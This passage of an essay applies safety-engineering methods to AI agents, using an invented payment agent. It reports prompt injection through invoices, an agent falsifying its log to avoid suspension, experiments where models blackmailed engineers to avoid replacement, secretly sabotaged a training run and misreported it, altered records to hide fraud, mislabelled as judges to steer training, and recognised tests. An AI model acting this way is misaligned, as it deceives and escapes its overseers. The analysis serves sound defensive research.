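For the kitchen-equipment firm's payment agent, the last part would cover, for example, how easily an invoice could manipulate the model. The system argument would cover the ledger check and the bookkeeper. If someone later found a new way to manipulate the model, the firm could see which claims depended on the model resisting manipulation and whether the ledger check still held, which a single verdict on the model would not show.

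Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, because harm also requires a person with a motive and resources, or a system that acts on the model's output. This is a good reason to analyse the setting in which a model is used. Like Khlaaf's proposal, though, it is less useful to a developer releasing a model to millions of people, some of whom will have a motive to cause harm.

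Safety cases have critics in their own industries too. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics, including Leveson, find little solid evidence that safety cases work as a method of regulation, and that industries have adopted them mainly because they seem reasonable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence, from the start of development.

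### Whether the frameworks claim too much

The most severe criticism comes from *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. All three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak for themselves, not for MIRI. They examined five companies' frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. They mainly object that the companies write as if a test gave an upper bound on what a model can do, when it gives a lower bound. They show this by adding the words they think are missing. For example, Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when it can only mean models that it has assessed as posing them.

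AISI's later measurements support them on this point, because the tests with a small allowance had plainly not shown the models' upper limit.

Collman and colleagues also object that the frameworks cover only dangers someone has thought of. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds by the minimal set of abilities needed to cause a particular harm. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a set always exists, because a model might help create a dangerous pathogen by having deep practical knowledge of biology, by being very good at learning new skills, or by planning well and delegating the work. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them because it did not understand the risk well enough. Collman and colleagues think this is backwards, since a poorly understood danger calls for more caution. The lists of dangers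 do grow, however, and by December 2025 Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation.

Developers can reasonably reply that they can't test for every danger, so they concentrate on a few that could be catastrophic. Nine of the 12 frameworks in METR's comparison set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks remain low but warns that its present methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems, which is more candid than the charge of overconfidence suggests. It also withheld a valuable product when its own policy did not require it to.

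That last example would probably not reassure Collman and colleagues, who write that companies depend on someone noticing a concrete problem before it is too late. Someone at Anthropic did notice a problem, but through an open-ended search that the thresholds had not prompted, and another company may search less thoroughly.

They want developers to publish figures for the total risk they think they are creating, the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, the reliability of the safeguards, and the risk they are willing to accept. A figure for total risk would be little more than a guess, because probabilistic risk assessment is difficult without a history of failures. The chance that a test misses something is more practical to ask for, because developers could start to measure it from their own records. If a company claimed that each of 20 models it released lacked some dangerous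 ability, and users later got three of them to show it, the company's inability arguments would have failed at least 15% of the time.

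## Attackers in place of random faults

Attackers deliberately search for abilities that a developer's tests missed, while other users sometimes find them by accident. Attackers also search for gaps in a system's defences, which changes how safety has to be calculated.

Suppose there are ten routes by which something harmful could enter a system. Nine are always closed, and one is open half the time. A random fault is equally likely to arrive by any of the ten, so its chance of getting through is

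1/10 × 1/2 = 5%

An attacker who knows the weak route always uses it and gets through 50% of the time. If the attacker can also see when the route is open, success is almost certain. Adding ten more closed routes would halve the chance of a random fault getting through, from 5% to 2.5%, but would not change the attacker's chances.

Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 is

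1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

The formula is the same for random faults, but a backup pump that has to start once a month would take more than 400 years to face 5,000 demands, while a program can send 5,000 messages in an afternoon. Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 5,000. Attackers can also search for an input that gets past every barrier, so multiplying the barriers' failure rates is a poor way to estimate how well they would stop an attack.

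### Risk estimates that the attacker can change

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US national laboratories proposed using probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for reactors, to assess terrorism. A common version multiplies three estimates:

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences

The risk analyst Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended this approach in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect.

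*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that an attacker may react to the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top two, and little chance of success with the bottom two, will choose the middle one, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might choose whichever attack the experts ranked first, and their prediction would then be correct whatever ranking they had given.

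Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partially, which would reduce the deaths at either to 200,000.

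The attacker may be able to investigate before acting, which could make protecting B a worse choice than it seems. The table shows the results for three cases, using Brown and Cox's numbers.

| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths if the defender protects only B | Expected deaths if the defender protects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
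| Whether B would work | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second case, the attacker switches to A after learning that B would fail. In the third, the attacker chooses A if both would work. The initial estimates of 30% and 60% stay the same in each case, but the best defence changes. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out could protect both targets, which adds 60,000 expected deaths in the first case but avoids 198,000 in the third. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of hedging over relying on a single best guess.

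They also suggest that better information for attackers can reduce the threat, but this is less convincing. About 28% of the time, an attacker who can check both plans will find that neither would work, and will not attack. But those attacks would have failed anyway, and a successful attack is still more likely than when the attacker can find out nothing.

Records of past attacks can be misleading too, as another invented example shows.

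| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the totals will strengthen the defences against type A. This could make matters worse by driving attackers towards type B, which succeeds more often for both groups. The example only works if elite attackers mostly chose type A, the less successful method, perhaps because it was cheaper. Even so, a company that ranks the threats to its AI agent by counting past attempts could make a similar mistake if most of those attempts came from amateurs.

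Ezell and Collins replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

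Brown and Cox are right that attackers make a fundamental difference. But their examples do not show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice, and Ezell and colleagues had called expected consequences only a "first-order indicator" of risk. The two sides also agree more than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, and mainly object to replacing that modeling with a single probability.

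Eisenberg and Alderson (2026) write in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* that decades of work have not resolved the dispute between the two approaches. Their example is a power grid that could have three kinds of blackout.

| Blackout | Probability | Electricity not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10% | 15 MWh |
| Large | 5% | 20 MWh |
| Severe | 0.1% | 1,000 MWh |

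Suppose engineers can prevent only one kind of blackout. Preventing the moderate one reduces the expected loss the most, from 3.5 to 2 MWh. But if an attacker can cause any of the three, the engineers should prevent the severe one, which reduces the worst case from 1,000 to 20 MWh. In a real grid, the worst case depends on how many components an attacker can disable, and a small change in that number can change which components most need protection. The engineers therefore need to decide what kind of attacker they are defending against.

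### The attacker that a reactor must withstand

US nuclear regulators decide for plant operators which attackers a plant's security must be able to defeat. They describe these attackers in a *design-basis threat*, much as a design-basis accident describes an accident that the plant's safety systems must withstand. The design-basis threat has been in the regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*.

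The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and know which equipment to target. They may arrive in several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from someone inside the plant. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyber attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2012) explains that more specific details, which can include the number of attackers, are classified. The secrecy makes it harder for attackers to bring just one more person than the guards have prepared for.

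The NRC uses intelligence about potential attackers to decide "how much physical protection is enough", according to its page *Threat Assessment*. Operators then have to show that their defences meet that standard, but they do not have to estimate the probability of such an attack. This avoids much of the difficulty that Brown and Cox describe, because the standard does not rely on a probability that an attacker's choice of target could invalidate.

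Someone still has to judge which attacks to plan for. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that when the NRC revised its rule after the 2001 attacks, it covered attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air. Preparing for a sophisticated attacker also does not guarantee protection from a less skilled one, since an amateur may find an unlocked door that nobody thought to check.

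Regulators also have to say what the attacker must not achieve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes keeping the design-basis threat but letting operators aim to keep any release of radioactive material below a set dose, instead of preventing significant damage to the reactor core. It would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", which the Commission considers equivalent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that would cause worse releases than the Three Mile Island accident. Protection can therefore become weaker or stronger even if the description of the attacker stays the same.

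The owner of the invented kitchen-equipment firm could write a simple design-basis threat for its payment agent. The attacker might be someone who can send any number of invoices and knows all the payment rules, but cannot change the firm's records or its payment software. A tester would then have a specific attacker to test the agent against.

The number of attempts matters much more here than at a reactor. An armed assault is expensive and conspicuous, so attackers cannot repeat it 5,000 times to find out what works. Someone sending invoices might be able to, so the description should cover how many attempts the attacker can make and what they can learn from each one. The developer of a general-purpose model would find such a description harder to write because they would not know what an attacker could gain from each customer's system.

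### STPA with deliberate causes

STPA-Sec adds deliberate attacks to STPA. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, designed it so that analysts would focus on the system that allowed an attack to succeed rather than on the attacker. The first three steps are the same as in STPA. Analysts consider intent only in the fourth, when they include deliberate acts among the possible causes of each unsafe control action.

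The reasoning is that a defender has much more control over which states the system can enter than over who attacks it. There are also likely to be far fewer dangerous states than possible attackers and methods. A constraint that keeps the system out of a dangerous state may therefore stop an attack that nobody predicted. For example, a program can block every payment above the value of an order, whether the cause is a misread invoice, a dishonest employee or a hacker.

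In *SAFE and Secure*, Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff (2017) make a similar separation between an error's immediate effect and its cause in another method of hazard analysis. They use the same categories of effect for accidents and attacks. A late message, for instance, belongs to the same category whether a faulty cable or an attacker delayed it.

This is a good way to begin, but the cause matters again when engineers choose a safeguard. Suppose a controller must act only on unaltered messages. A *checksum*, a number calculated from the message, will catch most random errors. But an attacker who changes the message can also calculate a new checksum, so enforcing the same constraint against an attacker requires a digital signature that the attacker cannot forge. STPA-Sec also does not specify how capable an attacker the safeguard must resist, so it works best alongside something like a design-basis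 threat.

### Stuxnet and the control loop

One example used to illustrate STPA-Sec is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. In that account, the damage occurred because the automatic controller had incorrect information about the centrifuges' speed and ordered them to speed up when they were already at their maximum.

Technical analyses of the malware instead describe Stuxnet inserting its own code into the industrial controllers that set the motors' speed. This code made the centrifuges run too fast and then too slowly, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The operators had a false process model, but the dangerous commands came from the attackers' code, not from a controller that had misjudged the speed.

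The difference affects the remedy. A second speed reading sent to the controller would not have helped, because the attackers' code could ignore it. A separate instrument might have helped if it had shown the operators the true speed or stopped the machines automatically. STPA-Sec can represent this attack as a change to the control algorithm combined with false feedback to the operators. The example is therefore inaccurate about Stuxnet, but it does not show that STPA-Sec would fail on it. An analyst does need to consider that an attacker may replace a controller as well as feed it false data.

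### What the extensions add

A control structure shows who commands what, but not necessarily the computers and networks that carry the commands. Two separate boxes on the diagram may run on the same server, so one break-in could compromise both. STPA-SafeSec adds a diagram of the computers and networks and a list of attacks that could alter information or make it unavailable, as Pereira, Hirata and colleagues describe in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*.

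Other extensions trace the flow of data. STPA-Sec focuses on commands that lead to harm, so an analyst can miss a leak that does not involve a wrong command. The payment agent might pay every bill correctly while its log exposes suppliers' bank details. An analyst using STPA can include privacy violations among the losses, but tracing the data makes such a leak easier to find.

Pereira and colleagues identify another gap, which is that neither STPA-Sec nor STPA-SafeSec explains how the safety and security teams will discover that their constraints conflict. In their example, a bank has a revolving door that detects metal. In an emergency, the safety team wants the door to unlock so that people can escape, but the security team wants it to stay locked so that an armed robber cannot get in.

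The researchers write each constraint in four parts: who acts, whether they must or must not act, what the action is, and in what circumstances. A program can then compare the 12 safety constraints with the 10 security constraints and flag this conflict. They resolve it by giving the door separate lanes, blocking the entrance in an emergency and letting people out under the guard's control. The program can only compare constraints that someone has written down, but it could help two teams find the problem before they build the door.

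### An invoice with instructions in it

Suppose a criminal sends the kitchen-equipment firm a copy of a real supplier's invoice, with an added sentence telling the agent to use the supplier's new bank account. The agent follows the instruction and pays the criminal. This is an example of *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in material that a language model will read so that the model acts on them.

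In STPA-Sec, the losses, hazards and control structure stay the same as in the earlier analysis. The list of unsafe control actions needs a new entry:

- UCA-5: The agent releases payment to an account that does not belong to the supplier. [H-1]

Ordinary STPA could have found this too, because a misread account number would have the same effect. But an analyst thinking about duplicate payments and wrong amounts could more easily overlook it. Thinking about attackers can therefore improve the earlier steps of the analysis, even though STPA-Sec formally introduces intent only at the end.

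The analyst next checks whether the existing requirements would stop the payment. R-2, which compares payments with the value of the order, would not, because the amount is correct. R-1 would hold further payments after £5,000 but would not stop this one. The analyst therefore adds another requirement:

- R-3: The payment software must take each supplier's account number from the firm's records, which the agent cannot change.

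Unlike a random error, the criminal might adapt to this rule. They could write the next invoice so that the agent asks the bookkeeper to update the supplier's record. The bookkeeper would then need to confirm any change by calling a number the firm already has for the supplier. After each new safeguard, the analyst has to repeat the analysis and look for the route an attacker would try next.

Attackers can also use a safeguard to harm the firm. Someone who wants to disrupt its deliveries could get the agent to pay £5,000 of next month's genuine invoices today. No money would go to the wrong place, but R-1 would then hold the invoices that are due. Like the bank with its revolving door, the firm has two constraints that sometimes conflict. It could reserve part of the £5,000 for invoices due that day.

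### Text that can be data or a command

The invoice also exposes a problem with the diagram, where the analyst drew invoices as an outside input, neither a command nor feedback. This works for most machines because their design determines how they interpret each input. For example, an attacker may be able to send a controller a false pressure gauge reading, but cannot use it to give the controller a new goal as long as the program treats everything from the gauge as a pressure reading.

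A language model receives the firm's instructions and the text of the invoice in the same prompt. The developer can label the invoice as untrusted and train the model not to follow instructions in it. But the label is also part of the prompt, and training makes the model likely to respect it but does not guarantee this. The analyst cannot tell from the diagram whether the model will treat a sentence as information or as a command.

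Any line in the diagram that carries text to the agent may therefore also carry commands. The supplier, or anyone else who can send the firm a document, becomes a possible controller of the agent, although the diagram gives them no such authority. Injected instructions could also cause a wider range of harm than false readings. A false reading can make a conventional controller take an action that its program would take in some other situation, while injected instructions might make an agent take any action its tools allow, including combinations the firm never had a reason to consider.

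Attackers have long exploited older software in a similar way, by typing database commands into web forms meant for names or addresses. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. No equally dependable defense exists for language models, which have to interpret an invoice to extract information from it.

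People do not separate data from commands perfectly either. Some bookkeepers, for example, believe fraudulent letters telling them to send payments to a new bank account. Control diagrams have always included people, so this weakness alone does not make STPA-Sec unsuitable for AI agents. But a letter that fools one bookkeeper may not fool the next, whereas wording that works on one copy of a model may work at thousands of firms that use the same model.

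Developers cannot yet rely on the model to resist injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The same injected sentence could also mislead a second model that reads the invoice. The payment software checks only the account, the amount and the order number, so the sentence could not mislead it.

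The rules for reactors assume that an attacker may have help from an insider, and the firm can likewise plan for its agent to help an attacker. It can ask how much damage would result if the agent did everything an invoice told it to. Suppose the agent can act only through the payment software, the software matches each order to its supplier, and R-1, R-2 and R-3 all work. An attacker could then make the firm pay the wrong bills first or pay some too early. But the money would still go only to suppliers the firm knows, within the value of its orders, and payments would stop at the £5,000 limit until the bookkeeper approved the log.

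## Components that pursue goals against their controllers

The rules in the payment software apply to every payment, so they protect the kitchen-equipment firm even when no outsider is trying to steal from it. Several things could lead the agent to pay an invoice that it had good reason to question. A criminal may have planted instructions in the invoice. The firm may have given the agent a badly chosen goal, such as clearing as many invoices as possible, which the agent is pursuing openly. Or the agent may be working against the bookkeeper, for example by leaving doubtful payments out of the log so that nobody suspends it.

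The payment would look the same in each case, but the firm would need different remedies. It can limit what planted instructions achieve, and it can correct a bad goal once the bookkeeper sees the results. If the agent hides the results, the bookkeeper doesn't know that anything needs correcting. Here, "pursuing a goal" means only that the agent adjusts its actions to bring about some outcome, whether or not it wants anything in the way a person does.

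### How people drift towards the limits of safe work

Safety researchers have long studied people whose aims lead them away from safe practice. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen described work as moving within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload is unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. People constantly vary how they work and keep the variations that save money or effort, so the work tends to move towards the safety boundary even if nobody decides to take a risk.

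Layers of protection make this movement hard to notice, because breaching one has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose the bookkeeper starts skimming the log because payments are capped at £5,000. The owner then raises the cap to £15,000, believing that the bookkeeper still reads the log every morning. Each decision is reasonable if the other safeguard is working, and the firm might run like this for a year without losing any money.

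Rasmussen saw this pattern in the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry accident. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each tried to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see how dangerous their combined decisions had become.

Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter cost-cutting, but only while they last. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them learn to work near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports simulations that reproduce the drift he described. The simulations are based on his description, so they show that his account is coherent but not that companies behave this way.

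Training a model by reward resembles this process. The training program tries many variations and strengthens those that score well. If the score counts cleared invoices, whether or not the firm owed the money, the agent will tend to pay everything, although nobody chose that result. Rasmussen's model explains the effects of a badly chosen goal quite well, but it is less useful for an agent that works against its overseers. His preferred remedy depends on workers staying on the safe side of a boundary when they can see it, and an agent that gains from crossing the boundary may cross it anyway.

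### Insiders

Organisations also plan for *insiders*, people who use their legitimate access to do harm. US security rules require nuclear reactor operators to plan for attackers who may have help from someone inside the plant, and many firms require two people to approve a large payment.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) extends the idea to AI. It defines an *agentic insider threat* as an agent that acts against people's intentions because of a wrong goal learned in training, without an outside attacker. The human equivalent is an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly distorted version of the company's aims. This employee passes security checks and does valuable work until an unusual situation exposes the difference.

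Testers can catch some models that pursue goals against their controllers, because real models do misbehave in tests. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under evaluation.

Precautions against human insiders vary in how well they work on AI systems. Restricting access works for an agent much as it does for a person. Requiring two approvals is less useful if both approvers are copies of one model, because they would probably have the same distorted goal. Dismissal and prosecution deter people but have no obvious equivalent for a model. However, a firm can test a model in thousands of situations before trusting it, which it can't do with an employee.

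### What a control structure can represent

STAMP can represent a controller with a wrong goal without any new theory. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI controller may pursue objectives it learned in training and can cause a hazard while operating exactly as trained. In the payment example, the analyst could add a loss scenario in which the agent pays more than the firm owes because its goal counts only cleared invoices. The existing rule against exceeding an order's value would stop many of these payments.

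An agent that misleads the bookkeeper is a greater problem, because the bookkeeper's picture of the agent comes from the log. Rasmussen observed that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Suppose the agent writes the log itself. The payment software stops the agent at £5,000 until the bookkeeper approves the log, but a log that leaves out the doubtful payments will look fine. The bookkeeper approves it, and the agent can release another £5,000. Over five working days, the firm could pay out £25,000 before anyone becomes suspicious. The analyst therefore adds a requirement:

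- R-4: The payment software must compile the log from the bank's own confirmations, and must not let the agent edit it.

An analyst using STPA can arrive at this requirement without knowing whether the agent is deceptive, because honest mistakes in its log would create the same need. But the remedy works only if a bank can confirm the payments. If the agent writes research software or legal advice, no comparable record shows whether the work is sound, so somebody has to judge it, perhaps with help from the agent's own explanation or another model.

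Barrett and colleagues cite a distinction between *passive* loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system properly, and *active* loss of control, in which the system undermines their oversight. STAMP suits the passive kind well, because a neglected log is a familiar sort of missing feedback. For the active kind, an analyst can use STAMP to show where false feedback would be dangerous, but needs other evidence to judge how likely the system is to provide it. Barrett and colleagues accept this limit and do not try to address *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, in their framework.

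### Adding goals to the diagram

A control structure shows commands and feedback but not what each part gains from them. A *causal influence diagram* adds this by representing a decision problem with three kinds of node: a decision, one or more payoffs, and other facts about the world. An arrow means that one node directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to influence if it maximises its payoff. Take some variable X, such as the contents of the log. Imagine that the agent makes its best decision, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. If this would change the agent's expected payoff, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. In symbols, for every best policy,

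E(U with X as it would be under d) ≠ E(U)

where U is the total payoff and both expectations depend on what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a payoff.

Suppose the payment agent's training gives it one point for every invoice it clears on Monday and Tuesday. It receives 40 invoices each day, of which 10 are doubtful, and it writes the log. If Monday's log shows doubtful payments, the bookkeeper suspends the agent first thing on Tuesday. The diagram treats the agent's plan for both days as a single decision and contains these paths:

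decision → Monday's payments → points

decision → Monday's log → suspension → Tuesday's payments → points

decision → Monday's payments → bank balance

| Plan | Monday | Tuesday | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only sound invoices on both days; accurate log | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Pay everything on both days; accurate log | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Pay only sound invoices on Monday and everything on Tuesday; accurate log | 30 | 40 | 70 |
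| Pay everything on both days; leave doubtful payments out of the log | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The best plan earns the agent 80 points, but the same plan would earn only 40 if the log were accurate. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the log, as well as the bookkeeper's decision to suspend the agent. No arrow leads from the bank balance to the points, so the agent has no incentive to control the balance and would empty the account only as a side effect.

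R-4 would stop the agent from writing a false log, and the best it could then do is 70 points. But the agent's payments still determine what the log shows, so they still affect its points. The agent would gain from making doubtful payments that the bookkeeper does not recognise as doubtful.

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the reward instead. In their example, a program recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. Posts can change users' opinions, which affect what users click, so the program has an incentive to manipulate opinions. The designers could reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences, so that changing anyone's opinions would not increase its reward.

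The firm could similarly score the agent's choices for both days as though nobody had suspended it. The agent would then get 80 points whether the log was accurate or false, so it would have no reason to mislead the bookkeeper. But it would still gain from paying all 20 doubtful invoices, and the firm would have to correct that badly chosen goal separately.

A designer could give points only for payments that the bookkeeper later judges to be right, but the bookkeeper's verdict would then lie on a path to the points. The agent could earn a good verdict by paying correctly or by misleading the bookkeeper, and either counts as control of the verdict under the theorem. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training had the same structure, since a model could earn them with good answers or with flattery. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same diagrams to design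 objectives that give an agent no incentive to control chosen parts of its surroundings, but someone still has to choose those parts.

The method assumes that the analyst knows the arrows in the diagram and that they stay the same, so an agent that acquires a new tool needs a new diagram. The theorem covers only a single decision. It shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

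For general-purpose models, a more important assumption is that the agent makes the best possible decision for a known payoff. The firm's real agent runs on a model that its developer trained on many other tasks, and the firm only prompts it to clear invoices. Nobody can say exactly what payoff such an agent maximises, or whether it maximises anything. Predicting what the model will do therefore requires experiments, and the diagram is most useful as a list of places to protect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) also describes its results this way.

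### From blackmail to covert sabotage

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models worked at a fictional company, learned that they would be replaced, and had information about an engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers designed the situation to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are not estimates of how often models would use blackmail in a real office.

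A later Anthropic investigation, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the behaviour largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have acted the way its earlier training text, including science fiction, suggested an AI would. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

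The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away, first with about 10,000 examples, similar to the tests, in which an AI resisted temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, did at least as well, although its examples were quite unlike the tests. The gains from better training material also survived later training by reward, so they were more durable than those from the safety campaigns that Rasmussen described.

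The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the original evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of alignment because the model had trained on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5, released slightly earlier, had also trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They warn that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

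Researchers have therefore had to look for new situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory and asked them to help with a training run that would remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. The agent had already objected to this on ethical grounds. Each model went through the scenario 20 times.

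| Model | Secretly interfered | Interfered but told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the job and reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked specific questions before release. Gemini had given ethical reasons for its objection, but without those questions the team would have released a different model from the one it had approved.

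Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted this scenario mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the counts are a poor way to rank companies. Twenty runs are also too few to rule much out, since a model that never interfered secretly in them could still do so up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Still, the behaviour can recur, and models told the team about an intervention much more often than they hid it.

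In another scenario, a company founder asked the agent to tidy up records in a way that hid a suspicious payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it instead warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. A control structure needs someone with legitimate authority at the top, so the analyst would have to decide whether the agent's duty to the founder ends when he asks it to conceal fraud. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should refuse to help further but not act against the founder on its own.

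Researchers outside the AI companies have also found such behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents took unauthorised actions in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

### A judge that considers how people will use its verdict

Developers increasingly use models to judge other models' work, and the people in charge use the verdicts as feedback. Lynch and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdict depends on its consequences. They used 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would support mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

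The researchers changed one sentence in the judge's prompt and kept the transcripts and correct labels the same. When they told the judge that the correct label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When they told it that the *wrong* label would have this effect, the rate fell to 16.7%, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. In some of the written reasoning, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then chose the other label to influence training.

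The stuck gauge at Buncefield also gave a false reading, but the reading did not depend on what the supervisors would do with it. Engineers can calibrate a gauge before installing it and expect the calibration to hold in use. A model used as a judge might pass a calibration test but give different verdicts once it has information about their consequences. Developers can check for this as the researchers did, by changing only the stated consequence and comparing the verdicts.

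They can also reduce the problem. With a stricter definition of following an instruction, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. It often gave no usable label instead, mostly because it declined to judge. This failure is much better, because an operator can see that a label is missing and ask a person. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, several Claude judges still gave wrong labels at rates of up to 26.7%.

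Several models from other companies gave wrong labels in only 1% to 14% of cases under the original conditions. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so another company's models might do worse on different subjects.

### When a model recognises a test

A model, unlike a pump on a test bench, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In the sabotage experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5, and models from other companies in no more than 2.

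Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced this suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to show whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. It may have treated the scenario as a story and played the part of a rebellious AI, in which case the test would overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

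The second possibility undermines the 3/n rule. If a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, the rule puts its failure rate below 0.1%. But if the model recognised 60% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 1,200 provide evidence, and the limit rises to 0.25%. If it recognised every test, the testers would learn nothing from the clean record about how it behaves elsewhere.

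Testers can make this correction only if they know which tests the model recognised. They can count the runs in which its output mentions that it might be in a test, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues chose main examples in which the model's output mentioned no such suspicion, but they acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

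### Whether the focus on the model is a distraction

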